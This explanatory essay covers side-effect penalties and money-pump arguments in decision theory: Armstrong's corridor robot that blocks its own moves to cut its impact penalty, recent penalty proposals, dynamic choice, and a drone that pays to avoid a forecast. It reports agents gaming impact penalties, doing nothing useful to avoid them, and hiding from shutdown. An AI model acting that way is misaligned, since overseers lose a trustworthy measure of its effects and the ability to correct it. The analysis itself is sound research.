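In a comment on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that the stepwise penalty has another fault, which is that it is time-inconsistent. In his example, a robot in a gridworld gets a reward for reaching a blue button, and a red button matters only for the auxiliary reward. The robot can take a short route that passes near the red button or a longer one that avoids it. It can also block one of its own moves for some turns.

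In a version with convenient distances, two parallel corridors run from west to east, with a wall between them and an opening at each end. The robot stands at the west end of the southern corridor, eight steps from the blue button at the east end. The trip takes ten steps through the northern corridor. A side passage leads south from the middle of the southern corridor, and the red button is three steps down it.

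Pressing the blue button gives a reward of 100, and the robot loses 1 for each turn it takes to get there. The only auxiliary goal is pressing the red button, which is worth 100 · 0.9ⁿ when the robot is n turns away. With λ = 1 and no scaling, the penalty for moving from n turns away to m turns away is 100 · |0.9ⁿ − 0.9ᵐ|. Over a run of steps in the same direction, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the nearest and furthest points.

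On the short route, the robot starts 7 steps from the red button, comes within 3 steps of it and ends 7 steps away again. The penalty is 2 · 100 · (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 50.1. On the long route, it moves from 7 steps away to 12 and back to 7, so the penalty is 2 · 100 · (0.9⁷ − 0.9¹²) = 39.2. The long route is worth 50.8, more than the short route's 41.9.

Now suppose the robot spends its first turn blocking its southward move for the next five turns. The red button was 7 turns away and is now 8, since the robot would have to wait one turn at the top of the side passage. The penalty for this is 100 · (0.9⁷ − 0.9⁸) = 4.8. The robot then walks east. Whether it takes a step or stands still, it will be 7 turns from the red button, because the block has to run out first. The step therefore incurs no penalty, and neither do the next three. The block expires as the robot leaves the middle of the corridor,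 and the rest of the walk incurs the usual penalty of 100 · (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 25.1.

| Option | Turns | Penalty | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 | 50.1 | 41.9 |
| Long route | 10 | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| Block the southward move, then short route | 9 | 29.9 | 61.1 |

The robot blocks itself, and would even give an outsider up to 10.3 more to make the block possible. Yet it still passes through the same squares as on the plain short route, only one turn later, and it would never have gone south on the way. Armstrong's point is that the robot removes moves it would never make, because the penalty depends on what it could do.

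The problem comes from the maximisation in Q_i. The value of the red button depends on the best way to reach it with the moves the robot has, so removing a move changes that value. A penalty on the number of vases broken involves no such maximisation, so blocking an unused move cannot reduce it. Changing the baseline does not help by itself, since the calculation includes the same maximisation with any of the three. This maximisation also made the penalty too small in the off-switch example, because the robot could still have disabled the switch one step later.

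### Consistent, but still motivated to bind itself

This robot is time-inconsistent by Armstrong's test, because it would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. A good reply is to treat the block as part of the environment's state. Standing in the corridor with four blocked turns to go is then a different state from standing on the same square with no block. The penalty becomes an ordinary reward that depends on states and actions, which is how Turner and colleagues treat it when they say that their reward function defines a new Markov decision process. The best plan at the start therefore remains the best plan later. After blocking its southward move, the robot walks to the blue button and doesn't prefer a different action at any step.

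The robot computes the same penalty for a given step whether it is planning ahead or about to take the step, so it does no harm here that the stepwise baseline moves along with the robot. If the baseline instead restarted each time the robot made a new plan, the penalty for the same step could change between planning and acting.

I think the reply is correct, but it only moves the problem into the reward, which now depends on the block. The robot still has an incentive to reach the states in which it is blocked. A designer who is told that this is consistent learns only that the robot will not reverse its choice to restrict its own options.

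Resolve would remove the variance-penalising agent's reason to restrict its own options, but not the robot's. In the coin-toss tree, the agent paid to lock in option B because it would otherwise have taken A on tails. A resolute agent could have kept to B without paying the fee. The robot has no such temptation to abandon its plan. Even if it resolves never to turn south in the corridor and never does, the penalty for the short route is still 50.1 because it could have turned south, so it still blocks itself.

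Resolve would lower the penalty only if the calculation treated the robot's promise as a limit on what it can do. That would be worse, because a robot that had credibly promised never to visit the red button could then walk past it without penalty, and it could avoid the penalty for any other auxiliary goal by making a similar promise.

A more promising repair is to compute the penalty as if the block did not exist. The blocked route then has a penalty of 50.1, the same as the plain short route, but takes one more turn and is worth 40.9, so the robot goes the long way round. However, it is hard to define what counts as a block. A robot might lock a door behind it or damage its own wheels, which has the same effect as deleting a move from its list. If the calculation ignores all such changes, it also ignores real losses of ability, which the penalty is meant to measure.

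Penalising only losses of ability, as relative reachability does, also removes the benefit of this particular block. Approaching the red button then incurs no penalty with or without the block, so the short route lowers the agent's score by 25.1 without the block and by 29.9 with it. But the designer gives up the protection against an agent that hides from shutdown. Penalising gains has a weakness too, as Naiff and Goel explain, because an agent can get round it by acting through other agents, whose abilities the penalty does not measure.

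### Side-effect penalties in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from small artificial worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes them as applicable only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation, not training. Several recent proposals do add a penalty to the agent's objective or to how it chooses actions, but they differ in whether that penalty still depends on what the agent could do.

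*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the original's stepwise inaction baseline and averages changes in several Q-values, but counts only the decreases. In the corridor, that rule would give the robot no reason to block itself.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. Corrigible agents are those that accept correction and shutdown. In the one-step version, the penalty is the average change in the expected value of some auxiliary utilities,

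(1/k) · Σ_i |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|,

where b is the agent's belief about the state S before it acts and b′ its belief afterwards. One of the u_i might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it does not. Such a utility describes the world directly, with no search for the best the agent could do later, so the robot's trick has nothing to work on. The price is that the penalty registers only what the auxiliary utilities describe. Nayebi also ranks low impact above the task reward, though below deference to humans, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth. The weights are far enough apart that a better result on the task cannot buy a side effect.

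In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the Q-values with arbitrary scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models. Whether an agent could gain by blocking itself therefore depends on what those overseers score.

*RLVP* (2026) penalises particular steps the agent takes, rather than its measured impact. The agent therefore cannot reduce its penalty by disabling a step it was not going to take. The experiments also show that the penalty depends on the task reward used with it. When the researchers trained agents on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run because the agents learned to avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful.

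## The case that agents should satisfy the expected utility axioms

Variance penalties, CVaR and caps on expected impact can all make an agent abandon its own plan, and the most direct remedy is to give the agent different preferences. The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argue for this remedy on general grounds. They hold that if preferences can make a well-informed agent pay for something it could have kept for free, the preferences are at fault, and changing how the agent chooses does not make them acceptable.

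### Why foresight does not protect a cyclic agent

The argument is easiest to follow for cyclic preferences, like those of the professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Such preferences need not come from confusion. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a buyer choosing among three boxes that each hold a red, a blue and a green Christmas ornament. The buyer notices only large enough differences in shade, and prefers one box to another if it is noticeably better in some colour and not noticeably worse in any. The buyer's preferences form a cycle if the first box has a noticeably better red than the third, the second has a noticeably better blue than the first, the third has a noticeably better green than the second, and no other difference is noticeable. An agent that compares options on several scores and ignores small differences could also have cyclic preferences.

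Foresight lets the professor escape the standard pump by refusing the second trade, but only because a refusal ends the offers. In Rabinowicz's version, the exploiter repeats any offer that the professor refuses, for three rounds in all. The professor accepts in the last round because no more offers will follow. In an earlier round, if the professor will trade in all m later rounds, refusing now leads to m more trades and accepting leads to m + 1. The extra trade always takes them one step further round the cycle, to a contract they prefer even after the fee. They therefore accept every time and end up with their original contract, having paid three fees.

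This reasoning has a gap because it relies on a prediction of what the professor would do after refusing an offer they should have accepted, and someone who has made one irrational choice might well make another. Gustafsson shows that if the professor expects such mistakes, a pump with repeated offers can fail.

The Upfront Money Pump is the tree from the first section in which the professor can pay at once to keep A, or refuse and hear offers of B and then C. It avoids the problem because it ends as soon as the professor pays. Gustafsson's argument that they must pay at once runs as follows:

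1. Suppose the professor can reach all three choices without choosing irrationally. At the last one they would take C, because they prefer C to A. The second choice is then between B and C, and they prefer B, so refusing B is irrational. But they can reach the last choice only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose instead that they can reach the second choice without choosing irrationally. Refusing B there would be irrational, as the first step showed, so they would take B. The opening choice is then between B and A minus the fee, and they prefer A minus the fee. Refusing to pay is therefore irrational, which contradicts this supposition as well.
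3. It follows that the professor pays, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing everything.

The professor never has to trust someone who has already chosen badly. If the professor's preferences stay the same when every contract gains a penny, the dean can also extend the tree until the opening fee exceeds $1,000,000.

### The Independence Money Pump

The same design works against violations of Independence. Let ApC be a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers BpC to ApC. It starts with BpC, and at the outset it can pay a small fee to keep that gamble and hear no more offers. If it declines, a chance event gives it either C, with probability 1 − p, or B and an offer to exchange B for A, with probability p.

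The agent would accept that exchange, because it prefers A to B. Declining at the outset therefore amounts to choosing ApC. The agent prefers BpC to ApC, even after a small enough fee, so it pays. But it could have had BpC without the fee by declining both offers, which would have left it better off however the chance event turned out.

The coin-toss tree from the first section is a pump of this form, with p equal to one half. The pump also works against two other objectives that violate Independence.

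| Objective | A, preferred by itself | B, preferred in the mixture | C, the other branch | Fee the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 0.2 times variance | 4 for certain | 8 or 2 | 12 | anything below 0.35 |
| CVaR at level ½ | 4 for certain | 8 or 2 | 12 | anything below 1 |
| Cap of 12.5% on expected time in bad states | $20 per step, 10% bad | $10 per step, 5% bad | 20% bad | any amount of reward |

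The last row is the most alarming. The capped agent foresees that it would take the $20 option at the junction and so exceed the cap. Only the locked-in plan meets the cap, and the cap takes priority over reward, so the agent will give up any amount of reward to lock itself in.

Gustafsson's argument relies on three assumptions about how the agent chooses:

- Separability. Once tails has come up, only what the agent can still get matters, so its earlier plan gives it no reason to refuse A.
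- Backward induction at points that the agent can reach without an irrational choice. Before the toss, the agent predicts that it would take A.
- A willingness to pay something, however little, for any option it prefers. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never paying.

Concluding from this loss that the agent is irrational requires two further assumptions. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that the rationality of preferences does not depend on which situations the agent happens to face, so preferences that would force an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The argument therefore does not depend on how often an agent will actually meet such offers, though that frequency does matter to someone designing an agent.

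This pump works only on an agent that strictly reverses its preference. An agent that looks only at the worst case prefers A to B, but if heads pays 0 it is indifferent between the two mixtures. To cover such cases, Gustafsson adds Completeness, Transitivity and a dominance principle, which says that making one possible result of a gamble worse makes the whole gamble worse. The worst-case agent violates this principle, because when heads pays 0 it does not mind losing 0.5 from its prize on tails.

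Many people have preferences that conflict with a close variant of Independence. In the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer $1 million for certain (gamble 1) to a 10% chance of $5 million with an 89% chance of $1 million (gamble 2). They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (gamble 4) to an 11% chance of $1 million (gamble 3). Gustafsson (2020) replies in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* with a decision tree that begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent chooses between gamble 1 minus a small fee and gamble 2. On tails, it chooses between gamble 4 minus a small fee and gamble 3.

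An agent with Allais's preferences pays the fee whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, it has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the fee in each case. If it had chosen gamble 2 on heads and gamble 3 on tails, it would have had the same chances and paid no fee. Someone who dislikes risk has as much reason as anyone else to object to paying the fee for the same chances.

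### Preferences or separability?

Each of these losses follows from a combination of assumptions, so it doesn't show which one to give up. The variance-penalising agent wastes its fee of 0.2 because it prefers A after tails and acts on that preference alone. An agent without the preference would not need to pay the fee. Neither would an agent that kept the preference but gave up separability, since it could take B as planned.

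Gustafsson replies that paying is sensible given the agent's preferences, and that the problem is the structure of those preferences, which prevents the agent from securing the free plan. But the preferences prevent this only if separability already holds, because a resolute agent with the same preferences does secure the free plan. The case for Independence can therefore be no stronger than Gustafsson's separate objections to resolute choice and to redescribing the outcomes so that "A after breaking a plan" counts as a different prize from A.

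Rabinowicz has a different reason to doubt that exploitability implies irrationality. He argues that an attitude can lead to losses and still be well founded. Suppose someone expects to be brainwashed into undue scepticism about some claim. They are right not to let this future opinion guide their beliefs now, but a bookmaker can still offer them a series of bets, each attractive when it comes, that together guarantee a loss. The comparison helps defenders of sophisticated choice, who also treat the later self as an obstacle to plan around. It fits the variance-penalising agent less well, because that agent's judgment is undamaged when the coin lands, and it applies the same formula to the same prizes but gets a different answer.

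### Hammond's argument from consequences

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) derives Independence without an exploiter or a fee. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, as opposed to disappointment at bad luck. Leonard Savage described such a mistake in 1954. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

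Hammond asks when a single rule of choice can explain everything an agent does in every finite decision tree. The rule picks out the acceptable results from those the agent can still bring about, each described as a lottery. It has to work for the whole tree and for what remains of it at any later point, which Hammond treats as a tree in its own right.

In the coin toss example, the variance-penalising agent picks A over B after tails, so its behaviour in the whole tree results in the lottery "12 or A". In a second tree, it must choose between "12 or A" and "12 or B" before the toss, and it picks "12 or B". Both trees offer the same set of lotteries at the start, but the agent's behaviour leads to a different lottery in each, so no rule of the required kind can explain both. To remove the conflict, the agent must rank A and B the same way whether or not they are combined with a chance of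 12, as Independence requires.

Hammond proves that such a rule exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both Independence and the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of Independence for events without known probabilities. Completeness requires almost no further assumption, because Hammond defines preference by what the agent picks from a pair of options, and the agent must always pick something.

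*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) separates the argument's premises, at least one of which opponents of the conclusion have to reject. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose also that only what lies ahead matters to its choices (consequentialism), and that it values a two-stage gamble the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities (reduction of compound lotteries). Then the agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it satisfies Independence. Dynamic consistency means that the agent acts in the decision tree as it would if it chose a whole plan at the start.

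| Premise given up | Who gives it up | What happens in the coin-toss tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Sophisticated choosers | The agent pays 0.2 to lock in B, or takes A if it cannot |
| Consequentialism | Resolute choosers | The agent takes B after tails, without paying |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Agents that value a gamble stage by stage | With step-by-step CVaR, the agent plans A and takes A |

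A sophisticated agent carries out whatever it decides to do, but it is called inconsistent when its decisions differ from the plan it would have chosen if it could have settled everything at the start. Giving up the reduction of compound lotteries has been less popular. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate this premise, but that dropping it makes probabilities in decision trees awkward to calculate. Dropping the premise can also lead an agent to waste money, as when the step-by-step CVaR agent pays up to 3 to hear a result all at once.

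The theorem rules out keeping all three premises together with a variance penalty. Hammond keeps the premises and gives up the preferences that conflict with them. The theorem is also compatible with rejecting a premise instead, so someone who already rejects consequentialism can accept the whole proof.

### Agents without definite probabilities

An agent that does not know the odds may be ambiguity-averse, meaning it would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains them in an unknown proportion. A $100 ticket pays out if a ball drawn from a given urn is a given colour. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a ticket on the first urn to one on the second, both when the winning colour is red and when it is black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both preferences.

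Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that an ambiguity-averse agent will pay for something it could have kept for free. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility, one rule that produces ambiguity aversion, values each bet at its lowest expected utility over a set of probability estimates. Suppose utility is measured in dollars and the agent's estimates for red in the second urn range from 30% to 70%. The agent then values any ticket on the second urn at $30 and any ticket on the first at $50.

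Suppose the agent now learns whether the two balls have the same colour. If they do, a red ticket on the first urn wins exactly when a red ticket on the second does, so it is worth $30. If they do not, it wins exactly when the second ball is black, so it is also worth $30. The ticket's value therefore falls from $50 to $30 whichever answer the agent gets, assuming the agent updates each of its estimates in the usual way.

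In the money pump, the agent starts with a red ticket on the first urn that carries a $1 charge and is worth $49 to it. It can pay a fee to keep this ticket and learn nothing more. If it declines, it learns whether the colours match and may then swap its ticket for a red one on the second urn, which carries no charge. It would swap whatever it learned, because the new ticket would then be worth $30 to it and the old one $29. Before it learns the answer, it also values the second ticket at $30, so it will pay any fee below $19 to keep the first. It could have kept the first ticket without a fee by declining both offers.

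The proof itself does not depend on maxmin or any other particular rule. Either answer to the question of matching colours produces one of two situations:

- If the balls match, a ticket on either urn pays the same as the ticket of that colour on the other, so the agent is indifferent between them.
- If the balls differ, the agent either likes the second urn's red ticket at least as much as the first's, or prefers the first's. In the former case, it has lost its original preference between the red tickets whatever it learns. In the latter, it has lost its preference between the black tickets, because a black ticket on the second urn now pays exactly when a red ticket on the first does, and the other way round.

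The agent therefore always has a preference that it knows it will lose, and a small charge like the $1 turns the loss into a strict reversal. Besides complete and transitive preferences, Elga and Gustafsson assume mainly that the agent ignores possibilities its evidence has excluded, and that a small enough penalty never overturns a strict preference. The result applies to any theory of ambiguity aversion that meets these conditions, including theories nobody has yet proposed.

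They also don't assume that agents expect to choose rationally even after an irrational choice, an assumption Teddy Seidenfeld needed for a similar result in 1988. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the tree ends once the agent pays. Sophisticated choice therefore doesn't save ambiguity-averse agents from such losses, contrary to what Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested in 2009. A variant of the tree exploits naive and myopic agents. A resolute agent would keep its first ticket and listen to the answer for free, so the argument over separability arises here too.

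Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a money pump shows irrationality only if agents with suitable preferences can escape it. Expected utility maximisers do escape in finite trees, because their best plan remains best at every later point. Escape is harder in infinite trees. Suppose each trade in an endless series adds to the agent's money, but an agent that accepts every trade must hand back all its gains and pay a penalty. Then even an agent that merely prefers more money to less ends up with a loss if it takes every improvement.

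Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight avoids this loss. If rationality required the agent to accept every trade, the agent would foresee the penalty and refuse the first one, so rationality cannot require accepting them all. The agent must still stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it would have gained more from one more trade. Gustafsson therefore condemns only paying for what one could have kept for free, not every failure to collect a sure gain.

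### Why Continuity is different

For Continuity, Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Hammond gives an example of preferences that violate this axiom alone. The example has three possible results, a, b and c, which could stand for success, harmless failure and catastrophe. The agent first minimises the probability of c, and maximises the probability of a only to break ties. These preferences satisfy every condition in Hammond's theorem, so one rule can explain the agent's behaviour in all finite decision trees. Hammond therefore has to add Continuity as a separate assumption to derive expected utility.

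An exploiter can still make money from such an agent. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that will almost certainly succeed but has a tiny chance of catastrophe. It will pay the same fee to remove that chance whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. In nearly every case, the agent ends up with the success it would have had anyway, minus the fee.

However, the agent gets something for its money, because it no longer faces a chance of catastrophe. To call the payment irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the ban on paying for nothing. It also forbids paying a fixed amount for a vanishingly small chance of gaining something the agent values infinitely more.

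Because this argument is weak, it does not rule out an agent that gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. Such an agent can keep to its plans and avoid every ordinary money pump. In practice, however, almost any action slightly changes the probability of catastrophe, so the agent would hardly ever consider its task.

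## The case for sophisticated choice and precommitment

Hammond and Gustafsson would replace the preferences of an agent that accepts a loss to hold itself to its own plan. Defenders of sophisticated choice let the agent keep its preferences, and think that accepting the loss is often the best it can do. They argue that an agent controls only its present act. It can intend to make a certain choice tomorrow, but it cannot make that choice today. It must therefore predict what it will do tomorrow, and a plan that relies on a choice it will not make is not one of its options.

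### From changing tastes to a game among selves

Strotz compared a person whose tastes change to a family of brothers who share the income of an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide the money, and each year the oldest dies. Each head of the family has favourites and knows that the next head will have different ones. He can set up an irrevocable trust, which corresponds to precommitment, or give his favourites extra now because they will get less later, which corresponds to consistent planning.

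Unlike the brothers, who want different things, an agent that violates Independence may want the same things throughout and still depart from its plan. Karni and Safra (1989), in *Ascending bid auctions with behaviorally consistent bidders*, extended the approach to such agents. They treat one decision maker at different points of a tree as different agents, look for an equilibrium among them, and call the result behavioural consistency. They apply this to an auction with a rising price, where a bidder may plan to stop at one price and want to stop at another once the bidding is under way. In one class of preferences they study, each bidder in equilibrium stays in as long as the price is below the bidder's value.

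A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is subgame-perfect if the same holds from every later point in the game, including points the players never reach. This condition excludes promises a player would not keep. Backward reasoning produces such an equilibrium when every choice point has its own player. The last player has nobody to predict and takes what it prefers. The player before it treats that choice as given and does the best it can, and so on back to the start.

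No player can then gain by changing one choice, though several might gain by changing their choices together. This makes no difference for an expected utility maximiser in a finite tree, because a plan that no single change can improve is also the best plan overall. But for an agent that violates Independence, the equilibrium can be worse than the best plan. Lotito reports that Karni and Safra still consider it unreasonable to adopt the better plan knowing one will abandon it, and call such a plan "self-deceiving".

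### Reasoning backwards without expected utility

Lotito uses an example from Kahneman and Tversky, by way of McClennen. At the start, the agent can take a ticket that pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise. If it declines, it has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of getting to choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and nothing otherwise.

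Like many people, the agent prefers the certain $2,400 to the gamble. Seen from the start, however, the gamble amounts to a 33% chance of $2,500, and the agent prefers this to a 34% chance of $2,400 and also to the ticket. It proceeds as follows:

1. It goes to the last choice and applies its own preferences to what it could still get there. It would take the $2,400.
2. It moves back one choice and attaches the surviving option to the chance event that leads to it. Declining the ticket therefore gives a 34% chance of $2,400.
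3. It compares the complete gambles that remain. The ticket pays $1 more in every case, so the agent takes it.

In a longer tree, the agent repeats the last two steps until it reaches the start. It has to carry whole gambles backwards, and cannot replace them with single values as an expected utility maximiser can. Suppose the variance-penalising agent from the coin-toss tree gets 12 on heads and has only option B, which pays 8 or 2, on tails. After tails, B is worth 3.2. Replacing B with a certain 3.2 would give the whole gamble a value of 3.73, but its correct value under the agent's formula is 5.15. Step-by-step CVaR makes this kind of substitution, so it values a gamble differently depending on when the result arrives.

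Ties need a further rule. Suppose option A yields 3.2 for certain, so that after tails the agent is indifferent between A and B. Before the toss it prefers B, because "B if tails" is worth 5.15 and "A if tails" only 3.73. In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) formalises consistent planning with a rule that breaks ties by the preferences the agent had at the preceding choice. The agent therefore expects to take B and does not need a lock.

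Under this rule, a tiny improvement in one option can suddenly make the agent's whole position much worse by its own standard. If A improves from 3.2 to 3.21, the agent strictly prefers A after tails, so its earlier preference no longer counts and the tree's value before the toss falls from 5.15 to 3.74.

Siniscalchi also describes sophistication without dividing a person into several selves, using the agent's ranking of whole decision trees at the start. In the original coin-toss tree, where A pays 4, a sophisticated agent values a free choice on tails at 4.80, the same as being held to A, and values being held to B at 5.15. It would therefore prefer to be held to B, but having B as an option adds no value. An observer can infer from these rankings, before the coin is tossed, that the agent expects to choose A on tails.

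### Credible steps and manageable calculations

A sophisticated agent never has to act against its present preference. In the coin-toss tree, the resolute agent must take B on tails even though it then prefers A. Some may doubt that an agent can do this, but the same doubt doesn't arise for the sophisticated agent. Jaffray favours a form of resolute choice but concedes that the sophisticated plan is the credible one and that it is unclear why later selves should cooperate with an earlier one.

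The agent also does not have to remember what it planned. If an engineer restarts it halfway through a task, it can reason backwards again from the current state and reach the same decisions, except possibly where options are tied. This holds only if the current state contains whatever the agent's objective depends on, such as a running total.

Jaffray adds that comparing all plans from the start can take too much computing power even in trees of moderate size. With three rounds, each a coin toss followed by a choice between two options, the agent has 16,384 plans to compare. If it reasons backwards, it makes only 42 two-way comparisons, one at each choice point.

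A sophisticated agent must predict its own later choices accurately. If it predicts wrongly, it may make a precommitment it did not need or start a plan it will abandon.

### Locks and dominated plans

The most visible drawback of precommitment is what the agent gives up to secure it. The variance-penalising agent gives up 0.2 to lock in B, and Strotz describes people doing much the same. He had his own nine-month salary spread over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would precommit far more often if they were certain about the future. Because they are not, they will also make sacrifices to keep options that might turn out to be useful, and precommitment removes such options.

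Sophisticated choice can also lead to waste when nobody is selling a way to precommit. In an example of Jaffray's, a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent is ambiguity-averse, so it treats a bet on red as a one-in-three chance, but a bet on black or on yellow alone as, say, a one-in-five chance. At the start, it can take a mixed ticket that pays a sure $1, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. If it declines the ticket, it sees the coin land and then bets on a colour, winning $100 if that colour is drawn. It can always bet on red. It can instead bet on black after heads or yellow after tails, and either of these bets also pays a sure $2.

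Once the coin has landed, the agent would choose red, which it values at $33.33, over black or yellow, which it values at $22 each. It foresees this, so it values waiting at $33.33. The mixed ticket wins with probability one third whatever the proportion of black to yellow. With the extra dollar the ticket is worth $34.33, so the agent takes it. But if the agent had waited and then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have won the $100 in the same cases and received $2 instead of $1, so taking the ticket leaves it a dollar worse off whatever happens.

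The choice may not even be the best compromise among the agent's selves. Lotito describes a case from the economist Dardanoni in which myopic choice Pareto-dominates behavioural consistency, meaning that consistency leaves some selves worse off than myopia does and none better off.

### Refusing free information

A delivery drone ranks options by CVaR at level ½, the average of the worst half of cases. The weather will be good or bad with equal probability. On the cautious route the drone delivers 12 parcels in good weather and 4 in bad weather. On the bold route it delivers 11 in good weather, and 8 or 2 with equal probability in bad weather. With a free forecast, it would know the weather before choosing.

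Without the forecast, the drone values each route by its worst half of cases, which is the bad weather. The bold route is then worth 5 parcels and the cautious route 4, so the drone takes the bold route. With the forecast, it would take the cautious route in either weather. In good weather the cautious route is worth 12 and the bold route 11. In bad weather the cautious route is worth 4, while the worst half of the bold route's results is 2. Before the drone hears the forecast, this plan is worth 4 rather than 5, so the drone will give up anything less than one parcel to avoid hearing it.

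| What the drone does | Good weather | Bad weather | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.5 to avoid the forecast, takes the bold route | 10.5 | 7.5 or 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Hears the forecast, follows its preference | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Hears the forecast, keeps to "bold if bad" | 12 | 8 or 2 | 5 |

By refusing, the drone loses the fee and, in good weather, the twelfth parcel as well. It would look to its owner as if the drone had switched off a working sensor.

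Objectives other than CVaR can also lead an agent to decline information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of Independence leads to a case like this, provided that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. If it learns before choosing whether C is ruled out, it will take A when it is, so accepting the information amounts to choosing the mixture with A. If it stays uninformed, it can choose the mixture with B, which it prefers, so it declines the information.

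The argument assumes that the agent can foresee its later choice and has no other way to prevent it, but the agent need not approve of that choice. The argument also assumes that the news changes only the agent's probabilities. An agent that refuses a medical result because it would be frightened has a different kind of reason, and Wakker would include the fear in the description of the outcomes.

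*The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) limits the result. It reports that information that removes all uncertainty never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. If the forecast also revealed whether the bold route would deliver 8 parcels or 2, the drone would get 12 in good weather and 8 or 4 in bad weather. This prospect is worth 6, so the drone would choose to receive the forecast. The problem arises with partial information, which is what most agents get.

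Siniscalchi defends refusing information as a trade-off between information and commitment, since staying ignorant can commit an agent to a plan. One of his examples shows how much an agent that can't commit may lose even when it accepts the information. A prize of $100 is in the left or the right box, and a signal points to one of them. The agent has a range of probability estimates and judges each option by the estimate least favourable to it. All the estimates agree that the signal is right 90% of the time, but they disagree about where the prize is, ranging from a 95% probability that it is on the left to a 95% probability that it is on the right.

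Without the signal, either box is worth $5 to the agent, while a plan to follow the signal is worth $90. But if the signal points left, the worst-case chance of winning with the left box is zero, because on the estimate that most favours the right box, the signal points left only when it is wrong. The worst-case chance for the right box is about 5%. The agent therefore picks the right box, and likewise picks the left box if the signal points right. Foreseeing this, it values the decision tree with the signal at $10. The signal therefore adds only $5 to its prospects, whereas it would add $85 if the agent could bind itself to follow it.

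### Precommitted and equilibrium investing

Finance has a more practical version of the same dispute. Investors commonly weigh the mean of their final wealth against its variance, and the two main approaches to such problems match the two ways of dealing with a later change of mind. Under a precommitted policy, the investor maximises the objective at the start and follows the resulting plan to the end. An equilibrium policy gives the investor no reason to depart from it at any date, given that they will follow it afterwards. *Variance strikes back* (2025) names Basak and Chabakauri among the first to apply consistent planning to mean-variance investing. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) explains how backward induction yields the equilibrium policy, with the investor at each date treating the later policies as already decided.

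A two-round example shows the difference. An investor values a final result at its mean minus one eighth of its variance. In each round, they can stake any amount on a fair coin, winning three times the stake on heads and losing the stake on tails. In the second round, a stake of x adds x to the mean and 4x² to the variance, so it is worth x − x²/2, and the best stake is 1 whatever happened in the first. The investor then faces the same problem in the first round, so the equilibrium policy is to stake 1 both times.

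The precommitted investor stakes 1.25 in the first round, then 0.5 after a win or 1.5 after a loss. Betting less when ahead and more when behind brings the results of the two branches closer, which lowers the variance as seen from the start. By the second round that benefit is gone, and the investor would rather stake 1.

| Policy | First stake | Second stake | Mean | Variance | Value at the start |
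|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 1.25 | 0.5 after a win, 1.5 after a loss | 2.25 | 9 | 1.125 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Naive | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 10.25 | 0.97 |

The gap between the two policies widens as the number of rounds grows. Over ten rounds, the precommitted policy is worth 16.6 at the start and the equilibrium policy is worth 5. But after losing the first nine rounds, the precommitted investor has to stake about 38, though by then they would prefer to stake 1. A tenth loss would bring their total losses to 193, compared with 10 under the equilibrium policy. It is easier to see why someone would doubt their resolve here than in the coin-toss tree.

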